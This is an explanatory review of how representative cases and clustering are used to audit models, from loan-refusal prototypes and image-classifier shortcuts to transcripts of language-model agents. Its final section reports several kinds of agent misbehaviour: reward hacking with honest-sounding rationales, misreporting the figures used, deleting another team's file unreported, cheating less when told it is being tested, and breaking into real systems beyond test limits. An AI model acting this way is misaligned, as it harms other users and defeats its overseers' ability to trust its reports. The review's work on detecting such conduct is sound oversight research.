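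In all, 488 people took part in at least one of the three experiments. When the explanations used prototypes, with or without heatmaps, people whose explanations depended on their mistakes scored higher on average than the comparison group. With heatmaps alone, there was no clear difference between the groups. Results varied so much between participants that the advantage may not be real, but the idea would be easy to try with loan reviewers. For example, a reviewer who keeps expecting debt to be the reason for a refusal could next see a refusal driven by postcode.

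### Clips of an agent's behaviour

Watching an agent play hundreds of games is as impractical as reading every refused loan. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore made short video summaries from the moments when an agent's decision mattered most. They scored the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over every available action a,

where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a. If two turnings lead to estimates of 50 and 49, the choice between them has an importance of 1. If one action is worth 50 and another leads to a crash worth −200, the importance is 250.

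1. The program runs the agent through 50 games and scores each situation.
2. It keeps the five most important situations, with a minimum gap between them so that the clips don't overlap.
3. It shows each one as a clip of 40 steps, including what happened just before and after.

In a variant, each new situation can replace only the most similar clip already in the summary, rather than the least important one. This keeps the summary from filling up with versions of the same narrow escape.

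Participants watched summaries of agents that played a version of Pac-Man with different levels of skill, then chose one to play on their behalf. They were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after watching clips of important moments than after watching random clips or the first clips from the game. Making the clips of important moments more diverse helped further. Because all the participants watched clips, the study tested how the selection of clips affected their judgment. It measured their decisions as well as their opinions.

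However, people were deciding which agent was better, and they can choose correctly without knowing what either agent would do next. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar point about earlier user studies, which mainly measured how proficient an agent seemed and whether people should trust it. The importance scores also come from the agent's own estimates, so a danger the agent never learned about may get a low score and be left out of the summary, even though a reviewer would want to see it.

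Separate summaries can also be a poor way to compare two agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents with very different overall ability may act alike in the most important situations, so their summaries will look the same. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what either agent would have done in the situations shown for the other. Similarly, a lender comparing an old model with a new one would learn more from seeing how both decided the same applications, especially those on which they disagree, than from seeing each model's medoids.

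*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared clips chosen by the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS with a summary that a language model wrote from a log of 50 runs. Because the model's output varied, the researchers generated ten summaries and ranked them by distance from their centroid. They used the fifth closest because they had found that the ones nearest the centroid tended to be too general.

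After watching a longer video of an agent, 192 participants saw both a text summary and a summary made of clips, and 75.5% thought that the text gave a better understanding of the agent's behaviour. They then saw either text or clips and had to match each of three summaries to a video of the right agent. Neither group was significantly more accurate on any of the three, although the text group was significantly more confident for one agent.

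So people can strongly prefer an explanation that doesn't measurably improve their judgement. Ford and Keane's participants judged better with the explanations they were given, but didn't prefer them. These results are a reason to give little weight to the credit practitioners' preferences, or to any rating of how helpful an explanation feels, when choosing a method for reviewers.

### From one case to its group

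Participants in these experiments compared whole models, removed words, or predicted one output at a time. None were asked to look at a group's representative case and then judge cases in the group they had not read. The experiments therefore did not test the step a lender depends on, which is extending a verdict from one file to the rest.

Two findings suggest that people may generalize too far from the examples they see. Admoni and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's understanding of an agent depended heavily on which demonstrations they saw. Yang and colleagues' participants filled gaps in their knowledge with their own views. If a reviewer thinks debt is the natural reason to refuse a loan and reads one refusal based on debt, they may assume that the unread refusals are similar. But both findings are indirect evidence, and some reviewers may be more cautious when an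 applicant's loan is at stake.

The eleven refused loans could be used for a simple test. Every reviewer reads loan 6, in which debt has 80% of the attribution, and estimates how many of the other refusals in a group rest mainly on debt. For half of the reviewers, the group is loans 1 to 6, and the right answer is all five of the others. For the rest, the group is all eleven loans, and the right answer is five of the other ten.

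Reviewers who see only the file cannot tell the two groups apart, so high estimates in both would show that they assume a group is uniform. Some reviewers could also see the largest distance from loan 6 to any member of its group, which is 0.15 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. If their estimates differed between the groups, the distance would be helping them tell the groups apart. The experiment could also use a random case or a boundary case, and compare how far people's estimates were from the truth.

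Several other choices a lender has to make also lack good evidence. Apart from the four-person pilot of MMD-critic, none of these experiments tested whether adding atypical cases helps. None compared a medoid with a random member of the same group. The faults people had to find were mostly common or had been placed in front of them. Most participants were crowd workers or students, so the results may not hold for physicians or other specialists, who know more about the subject but may also project more of their own beliefs onto a model.

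## How specialists use representative cases to audit a model

It often takes specialist knowledge to judge a model's reasons. A neurologist, for example, can say whether the outline of a brain is a sound reason to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. An audit can therefore combine a program that groups a model's decisions with a specialist who judges the groups:

1. The specialist sees the size of a group, its representative and the explanation of that case.
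2. They ask whether people in the field would accept the model's reason.
3. They open more members of the group to see whether the same reason applies.
4. They name the pattern and, if possible, test it by changing the suspected feature and running the model again.
5. They decide whether to clean the data, retrain the model or restrict its use.

A specialist auditing the postcode group of refused loans would see that it has five members and that its representative, loan 9, has a postcode share of 0.90. If they object to postcode as a reason, they might open loans 7 and 11, which have the lowest and highest shares in the group. Both refusals depend mainly on postcode, so the specialist would ask the lender to rerun all five applications with a different postcode. If the model approves them, the lender could retrain it without postcode. Until then, a person could decide any application in which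 postcode dominates.

### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed that their horse classifier relied on a copyright tag by reading individual heatmaps, which highlighted the lower left corner of some photographs instead of the horse. They then ran SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps, on all the horse photographs and found four strategies. SpRAy produces only the groups, so a person has to supply the verdicts in the right-hand column.

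| What the heatmaps highlighted | Is it an acceptable reason? |
|---|---|
| A horse and rider | Yes |
| The copyright tag, in portrait-format photographs | No |
| Wooden hurdles and other signs of horse riding | It depends on the use |
| The copyright tag, in landscape-format photographs | No |

Anders and colleagues say that calling a feature an artefact often depends on what people expect of the model and on knowledge of the field. Hurdles often appear with horses, for example, so a program that sorts holiday photographs could reasonably use them to recognise horses. But a program that counts horses in fields shouldn't rely on hurdles, because it would miss horses with none nearby.

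Heatmaps only suggest what a model relies on, so the researchers also edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse". The same cuts barely changed the output of a neural network that was trained on the same collection but whose heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider.

But the neural network had a fault too. It accepted only square images, so software padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. SpRAy's eigenvalues for the aeroplane class had large gaps, which suggested distinct strategies, and in one of the groups the network turned out to be relying on the padding. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's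 output changed a great deal.

The aeroplane result is better evidence for auditing by groups than the horse result, because the researchers already knew about the tag in the horse images. It also shows that a model can look sound on one class and rely on a shortcut for another.

Lapuschkin and colleagues give another example in which the verdict on a model depends on where it is used. A network learned to play a pinball video game better than people do, but its heatmaps gradually stopped highlighting the flippers. The researchers looked at the games those heatmaps came from and found that the network scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over a switch. This is a good way to win the video game, but a real pinball machine would end the turn after a few strong nudges.

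### ImageNet and the choice of remedy

Earlier audits with SpRAy had mostly covered datasets with a few hundred images each. Anders and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet, which has hundreds of classes and more than a million images, by ranking the classes so that a specialist knows where to look first. They also studied a dataset of faces and one of skin lesions.

A shortcut is hard to spot in a single image because it usually appears alongside genuine evidence. A tagged photograph of a horse still shows a horse, and the model's answer is correct. Anders and colleagues contrast this with a deliberate attack, in which someone adds a trigger to training images and mislabels them. Those images look out of place in their new class, so a search for outliers can find them.

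Once the specialist has named the shortcut, there are several ways to deal with it:

- The developer can delete the affected images and retrain the model. This is simple, but it also discards whatever was useful in those images. For the horse classifier, it would mean losing about a fifth of the horse photographs. Retraining a large model can also be very expensive.
- The developer can add the shortcut to images of every class and continue training. If every class has copyright tags, a tag no longer helps to identify horses. Anders and colleagues call this A-ClArC.
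- The developer can remove the trace of the shortcut inside the network, with little or no further training. This method, P-ClArC, compares the network's internal activity on images with and without the shortcut, finds the direction in which they differ, and cancels that part of the signal.

P-ClArC cancels the signal for every class at once, but Delzer and Bender point out that a shortcut for one class may be a valid feature of another. Snow, for example, is weak evidence that an animal is a wolf but helps identify a ski slope.

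Some other methods retrain a model and penalise explanations that highlight the shortcut. Anders and colleagues warn that this may not work, because a model's attributions can change while its predictions stay the same. After any correction, an auditor should run the model again on edited images instead of relying on cleaner heatmaps.

### A disputed reason in brain scans

Specialists may also find that a model's reason for a decision is partly sound. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* examined networks that distinguish MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. Researchers often prepare these scans by skull-stripping, in which software deletes everything outside the brain. This usually improves accuracy but also creates a sharp artificial edge around the brain.

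The study used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. The researchers made eight versions of every scan: the original greys and black and white at three brightness thresholds, each with and without the skull. They trained the same type of network up to 30 times on each version. They also tested the networks on 759 scans from Austrian datasets, where calling everyone healthy would have been right 53% of the time.

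| Version of the scans | Accuracy on test scans from the main dataset | Accuracy on the Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head, original greys | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Whole head, black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 69.5% |
| Skull removed, original greys | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull removed, black and white, lowest threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull removed, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |

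Converting a skull-stripped scan to black and white removes the contrast between grey and white matter, but accuracy on the main dataset hardly fell. The heatmaps of the skull-stripped versions also concentrated on the brain's edge. The researchers concluded that the networks relied mainly on the brain's volume and outline, which they called a shortcut.

A neurologist might not reject that reason outright, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors already use the volume of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, as a marker. But the networks may have learned how one piece of software draws the brain's edge. The results on the Austrian scans support this concern. The advantage of skull-stripping almost disappeared there, and two of the black-and-white versions did little or no better than calling everyone healthy. The researchers found that skull-stripping had introduced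 a systematic difference in brain volume between the main dataset and the Austrian ones, which may explain the drop. A hospital could use such a network, but only after testing it on the hospital's own scans.

The researchers also grouped the heatmaps with SpRAy and averaged each group. Of the networks they highlight, only the one trained on whole-head images converted to black and white at the highest threshold had groups that matched the split between patients and healthy people. One of its groups emphasised the left insular cortex, a region deep in the side of the brain. Another was similar but also emphasised parts of the skull, which they described as an unexpected way to recognise Alzheimer's disease.

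An average heatmap is a centroid, so it may not match any patient's heatmap. If half of a group's heatmaps highlighted the skull and half highlighted the insular cortex, the average would highlight both, and a specialist might wrongly conclude that the network used both regions together. Viewing the medoid and a few random scans from the group would help show whether individual heatmaps highlight both regions.

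The researchers also grouped the networks' mistakes separately. For the network trained on skull-stripped scans in the original greys, the healthy people it wrongly classed as patients formed two groups. The heatmaps in one group concentrated on the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and those in the other put more emphasis on the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The patients it missed formed a single group. An auditor who knows the correct diagnoses could start with groups like these, since every case in them is a known error.

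### How physicians respond to similar cases

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2022), Suresh, Lewis and colleagues watched 11 physicians and three final-year medical students work with a model that sorted heartbeats into four types. The model was 98.3% accurate overall but only about 70% accurate on the two rarest types. Participants thought aloud as they decided what type each heartbeat was and how much to rely on the model.

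They used three displays, with 12 heartbeats in each. One showed the predicted type and its probability, and used LIME to highlight the parts of the heartbeat that mattered most. Another showed the 50 most similar heartbeats from the training data, overlaid, along with a chart of their types. The last added an editor for stretching or flattening the heartbeat to see how the output changed. Four of the 12 predictions in each display were wrong.

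| Average agreement with the model | Highlighted features | Similar heartbeats | Similar heartbeats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| When it was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With highlighted features, participants agreed with the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The 14 participants accepted about 41 of 56 wrong predictions with highlighted features, compared with about 27 of 56 when they saw similar heartbeats. In many of the other cases, they wanted more information about the patient before deciding, which is often the right response.

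The recordings suggest why. Seven participants leaned towards the correct type using the highlighted features, then talked themselves out of it. One started to call a heartbeat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then looked for features to justify that label.

When shown similar heartbeats, all the participants gave the prediction less weight if the overlaid lines were messy. Eight also compared similar heartbeats of different types to work out what made the prediction uncertain. For example, one saw that the prediction was uncertain between two types because it was unclear whether the heartbeat had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike. The participant could then check for the P-wave directly.

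However, some of the improvement may have come from the chart of neighbours' types rather than the examples themselves. The chart made it easy to see when a prediction was a close call between types, while the highlighted features came with a single probability, which many participants found hard to interpret. A third of the predictions in the study were also wrong, a much higher share than a physician would see when using this model in practice.

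Similar heartbeats were least helpful for rare types. The training data contained few of these, so the "most similar" heartbeats often didn't look similar, and participants couldn't tell why the model had matched them. They didn't realize that the training data had too few examples until the researchers explained it. An auditor could have the same difficulty with a small group, which is a good reason to show the group's size.

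These heartbeats were the nearest neighbours of one input, not representatives of a group. A physician who finds them convincing has a reason to accept that one prediction but has learned little about the model's other decisions.

ProtoDash can pick prototypes for a whole dataset or for a single case. In an example from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a loan officer uses it to find past customers who resemble one applicant. Comparing the applicant with them may help the officer decide on that application, but it can't show whether the model's refusals are sound overall.

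### Ratings and preferences

Prototypes built into a model are closer to group representatives, because each is a real training case that the model compares with many inputs. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) asked seven final-year medical students to rate prototypes for four heart conditions, without telling them which model each prototype came from. One model had learned its prototypes directly from labelled recordings. The other, ProtoSSL, had first learned recurring patterns from unlabelled recordings and then matched them to diagnoses.

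| Ratings of "good" | ProtoSSL | Learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| The prototype is a convincing match for the patient's recording | 82.9% | 67.9% |

The p-value for both comparisons was 0.0156, the lowest this test can give with seven people, so every student must have rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions. Yet ProtoSSL was slightly worse at the task, scoring 0.881 against 0.900 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can therefore predict better even when people with medical training rate its prototypes lower.

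An auditor should be careful with ratings like these, because the students judged whether a prototype was a good example of a condition, not whether it showed how the model decides. If a model recognised a condition by a flaw in the recording equipment, an accurate prototype would show the flaw, and a medical student would probably rate it badly. The study also included only cases that both models got right, so it can't show whether better prototypes help people notice mistakes.

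Yeo and colleagues cite a study in which credit experts found two prototypes too few and preferred three or four. That seems reasonable for a quick look at a group. If the files were chosen at random, going from two to four would reduce the chance of missing a pattern found in a fifth of the group from 64% to 41%. But people's preferences have been a poor guide to which explanations improve their judgement, and four files are far too few for a decision about every member of a large group.

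### Labelling a whole group after reading a few members

An auditor may label a whole group of images after looking at a few of them, as Delzer and Bender did to mark which training images contained a shortcut. They tested how well this works by running the same correction methods with true labels and with labels from SpRAy.

Researchers trained a network on each of nine versions of five image collections, and each network relied on a shortcut. In one version, the network had to recognise smiles. It learned to use a watermark instead, because the watermark was bold on 490 of the 500 smiling faces and faint on 490 of the 500 others. The remaining 20 images are essential for correcting the network, because they are the only ones in which relying on the watermark gives the wrong answer.

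| | Not smiling, faint | Not smiling, bold | Smiling, faint | Smiling, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number of images | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 |
| Number according to SpRAy | 470 | 30 | 12 | 488 |
| Number of those with the right label | 466 | 6 | 7 | 485 |

Overall accuracy can be high even when most of the labels in a rare group are wrong. SpRAy got 964 of the 1,000 labels right, but assuming that every smiling face had a bold watermark and every other face a faint one would have given 980 correct labels. Of the 30 images that SpRAy labelled as not smiling with a bold watermark, 24 had a faint one.

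For four of the nine versions, Delzer and Bender couldn't get usable labels at all. On the other five, they compared four correction methods that need labels, and one that doesn't:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images of each kind.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network, with extra weight on the kinds of image it handles worst.
- P-ClArC cancels the shortcut's signal inside the network.
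- RR-ClArC retrains the network and penalises it for responding to that signal.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network changes its answer, then asks an expert whether the correct answer has really changed. Altered images for which it hasn't go back into the training data with the original label.

They measured accuracy separately for each of the four kinds of image and averaged the results, so that rare kinds counted as much as common ones. The table shows this figure averaged over the five versions. Without any correction, the figure was 63.7%.

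| Method | With true labels | With SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | 85.0% (no labels needed) | 85.0% (no labels needed) |

On average, correction with SpRAy labels worked better than no correction but worse than correction with true labels, though results varied widely. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% with true labels but 68.8% with SpRAy labels, which was worse than the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Across all 20 comparisons, SpRAy labels did worse in 14, better in five and equally well in one. The table leaves out the four versions where SpRAy failed, so it overstates how well SpRAy worked.

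CFKD's advantage depends on having an expert with a lot of time. In these tests the expert was another network trained on balanced data. It judged four altered copies of each image, or about 4,000 copies for a typical version. A human specialist would have to look at all of them, which is the kind of work that representative cases are meant to avoid.

#### Why rare cases and complex features cause trouble

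Ten images may be too few to form a group. If they differ in other ways, their heatmaps may have little in common, and the clustering method will spread them among the majority. Features unrelated to the intended shortcut can also stand out more than the shortcut itself. In one collection of tissue images, the shortcut was a colour tint that differed between two hospitals, but SpRAy instead separated a few images that had a black bar across them and were all in the same class by chance.

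Heatmaps are harder to match when the shortcut is a complex feature. In another collection, the network had to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender. People judge gender from many features, such as a beard, the eyebrows or the chin, and the network may have relied on different ones in different photographs. SpRAy often grouped these photographs by background colour instead. The watermarks in the smile images were hard to group because every image had one and they ranged continuously from faint to bold, with no natural dividing point.

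Simple features can work well even when they are rare. Nearly all the labels were right for images of a small square on a plain background, where the shortcut was the background's brightness.

Unlike an auditor, Delzer and Bender also knew in advance which shortcut they were looking for. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand. They tried many settings, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could reproduce their results.

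#### Checking the labels

An auditor can catch some of these errors quickly. In the group of 30 images where only six labels were right, checking two random images would reveal at least one wrong label about 97% of the time, and checking all 30 would not take long.

Errors in the large groups are harder to find. The auditor needed the ten rare images of unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, but SpRAy put four of them in the group of 470 with faint watermarks. An auditor who checked 50 random images from that group would miss all four about 64% of the time.

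If there isn't time to check everything, a good place to start is the validation set, the separate images developers use to choose among corrected versions of a model. In most of these tests, it contained only two images of each rare kind, so one wrong label could change which version looked best. With SpRAy labels on the smile images, the chosen version of RR-ClArC scored 57.0%. Another of its 20 leading candidates would have scored about 68.7%, the score of the version chosen with true labels. The correction had worked despite errors in the training labels, but errors in the validation labels led the researchers to choose a worse version. That validation set had only 200 images, few enough for a specialist to label by hand.

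## Representative conversations and task runs from language models

For a language model, the decision under review is often a whole conversation. It can also be a run, in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps to complete a task. A transcript is the full record of a conversation or run.

Unlike a loan refusal, a transcript has no fixed list of features, and usually no attribution vector to cluster. It also takes much longer to read. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, one agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word). At 250 words a minute, 20,000 tokens take an hour to read and 200,000 take ten hours, so a reviewer may not have time to read even one long transcript.

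### The model's own account

Many transcripts include the model's stated reasoning, but this may not be the real reason for its decision, so it is an unreliable substitute for an attribution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* studied agents that exploit a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The agent wrote out a rationale for the exploit in 72% of these episodes, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving, and gave no rationale in the rest. A program that grouped runs by their stated reasons could easily put both kinds of episode among the honest runs.

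Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In experiments by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models did not consistently admit that they had tried to cheat, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what was allowed.

An agent's account of its work can also mislead a careful person, as peralice (2026) describes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. An automatic grader had marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. After skimming them, peralice suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's explanations sounded honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it claimed to have used. A reviewer therefore has to do the slow work of comparing what an agent wrote with the code, files and commands it produced.

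### From transcripts to named groups

Anthropic's Clio is an early example of a system that groups conversations by their summaries. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (*Clio*, 2024) used it to study how people use the company's Claude models without having staff read the conversations.

1. A model summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what task the user asked for.
2. A second model, called an embedding model, turns each summary into a vector, so that summaries with similar meanings are close together.
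3. K-means groups the vectors.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description for the group.
5. An analyst browses the titles. Authorised staff can also open representative conversations from a group.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a company can afford to summarise far more transcripts than people could read. But each step can lose important details.

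*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Suppose a model summarised this run as "The agent freed up space by deleting a large file." The summary is accurate, but it omits that another team was still using the file, and no later step can recover that detail.

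A better summary might mention the other team, but most of its words would still be about disk space, so its vector would probably be close to those of ordinary clean-ups. The naming model would then be given a few members of a large group and would name it something like "Free up disk space". If 4% of the runs in the group had deleted someone else's file, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 66% of the time. The medoid would almost certainly be an ordinary clean-up.

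The question in the first step has the most influence, because it determines which conversations are close together. Asking "Did the agent affect anyone else's work?" would help separate the harmful deletion from the others, but someone has to think of asking it.

Clio also discards small groups of conversations to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies attacks on that protection, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cut-off. With that cut-off, someone reading the ordinary output would not see a pattern that occurred in only 20 conversations. Anthropic turns this filter off when it uses Clio to look for misuse.

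A group of conversations can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. A reviewer who read only a representative conversation would have approved it, because the evidence was the size of the group and the number of accounts.

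### How Anthropic checked Clio

Tamkin and colleagues checked the summaries and groups by hand, and tested the whole system on synthetic conversations whose topics they knew.

| What they checked | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 conversations | 96% accurate |
| Titles of groups of random conversations | 100 groups | 99% accurate |
| Titles of groups of conversations flagged as harmful | 83 groups | 96% accurate |
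| Membership of groups | 5,904 conversations | About 3% did not clearly belong |
| Topics of ordinary synthetic conversations | 19,476 conversations | 94% recovered |
| Topics of concerning synthetic conversations | 19,488 conversations | 84% recovered |

These results are good for describing what people commonly use a model for, but less reassuring for agent runs. The summaries' main fault was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations on several topics, and an agent run can be much longer than an ordinary chat. Inaccurate titles for flagged groups usually described the type of harm too generally, which could hide the distinction a safety reviewer needs.

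The synthetic test also used common topics. It had 20, averaging about 970 conversations each, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the method handles a behaviour that occurs only twice. The manual checks also did not test whether the representative conversations gave a fair picture of their groups, whose members can differ in important ways even when the title fits nearly all of them.

### Clustering agent runs

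More recent systems apply similar steps to agents. *TraceDance* (2026) follows Clio's approach to group 20,000 sessions, half from the coding tool Claude Code and half from another agent, OpenClaw. A model writes one short phrase for each session's subject area and another for its type of task, and k-means sorts each set of phrases into 20 groups. A session in which the agent fixes a bug could get the same two phrases as one in which it only hides the bug.

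Some sessions are so long that software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. For those, *TraceDance* writes its phrases from the text before the first compaction. That should be enough to identify most tasks, but nothing the agent did later can affect the grouping. A stronger model then names the groups and checks that they are coherent, which is useful, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the phrases. To test for bad behaviour, *TraceDance* uses a separate, predefined catalogue, with entries such as blaming the environment for a failure the agent caused.

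*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a judge model that receives the full log, the intended solution and the files the agent left behind, so it can compare the agent's claims with the result. The judge describes six aspects of each run, including how the agent planned and how it checked its work, but it records only one root error per run. If a run has two separate faults, one may go unrecorded. The judge also names each group from a sample of its members, so the name still needs testing on the other members.

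Names for groups of answers are unreliable when they are based on very few examples. In an example from *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), a program grouped an agent's answers about whether to allow access, and a model named each group from three of its members. One group had 58 answers, another had 37, and the remaining three were each in a group of their own. Those three were treated as negligible in the analysis. There were no correct answers to check the groups against, so a user decided which group was desirable. In access control, a single wrong answer can let in an intruder, so although the three unusual answers may well be harmless, reading them all would take little time and could reveal a serious error.

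Other methods exclude rare behaviour by design. *AgentHabit* (2026) asks a model to compare transcripts of the same task and propose ways they differ. Its instructions rule out any difference that picks out individual transcripts or puts nearly all of them in one group. This makes sense for describing working habits, but both rules would exclude cheating that occurred in only one of a hundred runs.

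*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses numbers instead of summaries, so its descriptions are closer to attribution vectors. It describes 126 combinations of a language model and agent software by 16 features, including how often errors lead to more errors and how often the agent recovers. An error rate alone would not distinguish an agent that recovers quickly from one whose errors lead to more errors. But each feature is a median over hundreds of runs. If one feature counted how many times an agent cheated in a run, its median would be zero for any agent that cheated in fewer than half of its runs.

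People can also group transcripts themselves. For *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that shop online, one researcher read some of the transcripts without a fixed scheme, then drew up a list of behaviours and labelled all 200 runs. A second researcher reviewed the labels. The researchers looked for evidence beyond the labels before concluding that agents had failed. For example, when agents seemed to stop searching too early, the researchers moved a product into a sponsored slot, kept the rest of the decision the same, and looked at how the agents' choices changed. This test doesn't depend on the agents' stated reasons.

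### Two models that rarely cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, as Faisal reports. Neither model cheats in a typical run, so a reviewer who read one typical run from each would have no reason to prefer Astra, even though Fable cheated about five times as often.

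The table applies the earlier formula for random samples, assuming that each run is an independent random draw.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Chance that ten random runs show no cheating | 92% | 66% |
| Random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case | 373 | 72 |

A reviewer who read ten random runs from each model would have a 61% chance of seeing no cheating. At an hour per run, reading 373 runs would take more than nine working weeks, and reading 72 would take nearly two.

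Real test runs are not independent draws. Gray Swan's score is an average over 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports that the test repeats each variant five times. Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, reading 14 random runs from the one scenario would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of cheating, while runs from the others would show none. A reviewer who picked five scenarios at random and read every run in them would miss the one with cheating 80% of the time. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so a reviewer can see where the cheating is concentrated before choosing what to read.

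The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A reviewer would need 249 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a case if the true rate were 1.2%, but only 37 if it were 7.8%.

Rates can also depend on what the agent is told about the test. In one artificial environment that invites cheating, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that even a random sample of test runs may not represent how an agent behaves in ordinary use.

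### Searching for rare behaviour

Typical cases describe a model's common behaviour well, but finding rare behaviour requires a targeted search. Tamkin and colleagues, who built Clio, say it is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Docent, a tool for analysing agent transcripts, is better suited to this. Meng, Huang and colleagues released it through the research group Transluce in *Introducing Docent* (2025). It originally let users search for a behaviour and then cluster the results. Transluce no longer recommends that as the main way to use the tool (*Search and clustering*), but its current method keeps the same order (*Analysis Plans*). A model reads every transcript separately with a specific question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and a later step groups the answers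 by cause. Because the search comes before the grouping, a behaviour found in three transcripts can still form a group of three.

The result depends on the question and on how the model reads the transcripts. Transluce advises users to check the steps behind a report's claims, and notes that each step can cite only the material passed directly to it. If the grouping step receives only the answers, it can't cite the original transcripts, so a reviewer has to check claims against them.

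*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared model judges with human review on programming tasks that made cheating easy. The judges were very good at detecting clear cases, such as agents editing the test files. Borderline cases still need a human reviewer, who should read the code as well as the agent's explanation.

A search can also miss cases because the list of transcripts is incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan had left out some runs with internet access, which contained a fourth.

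Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others as serious. If each incident took up one transcript, a reviewer choosing transcripts at random would need to read about 254 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident.

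Once a search has found the rare cases, a representative case can help explain them. In a separate test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A typical run would have shown nothing wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of the nine transcripts in depth but also covers the other eight, so readers don't have to assume that all nine were alike.

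Reading a random sample of the transcripts a search did not flag can show whether the search missed something common, but it can't rule out rare cases. After a search as large as Anthropic's, even 1% of the unflagged transcripts would be about 4.7 million.
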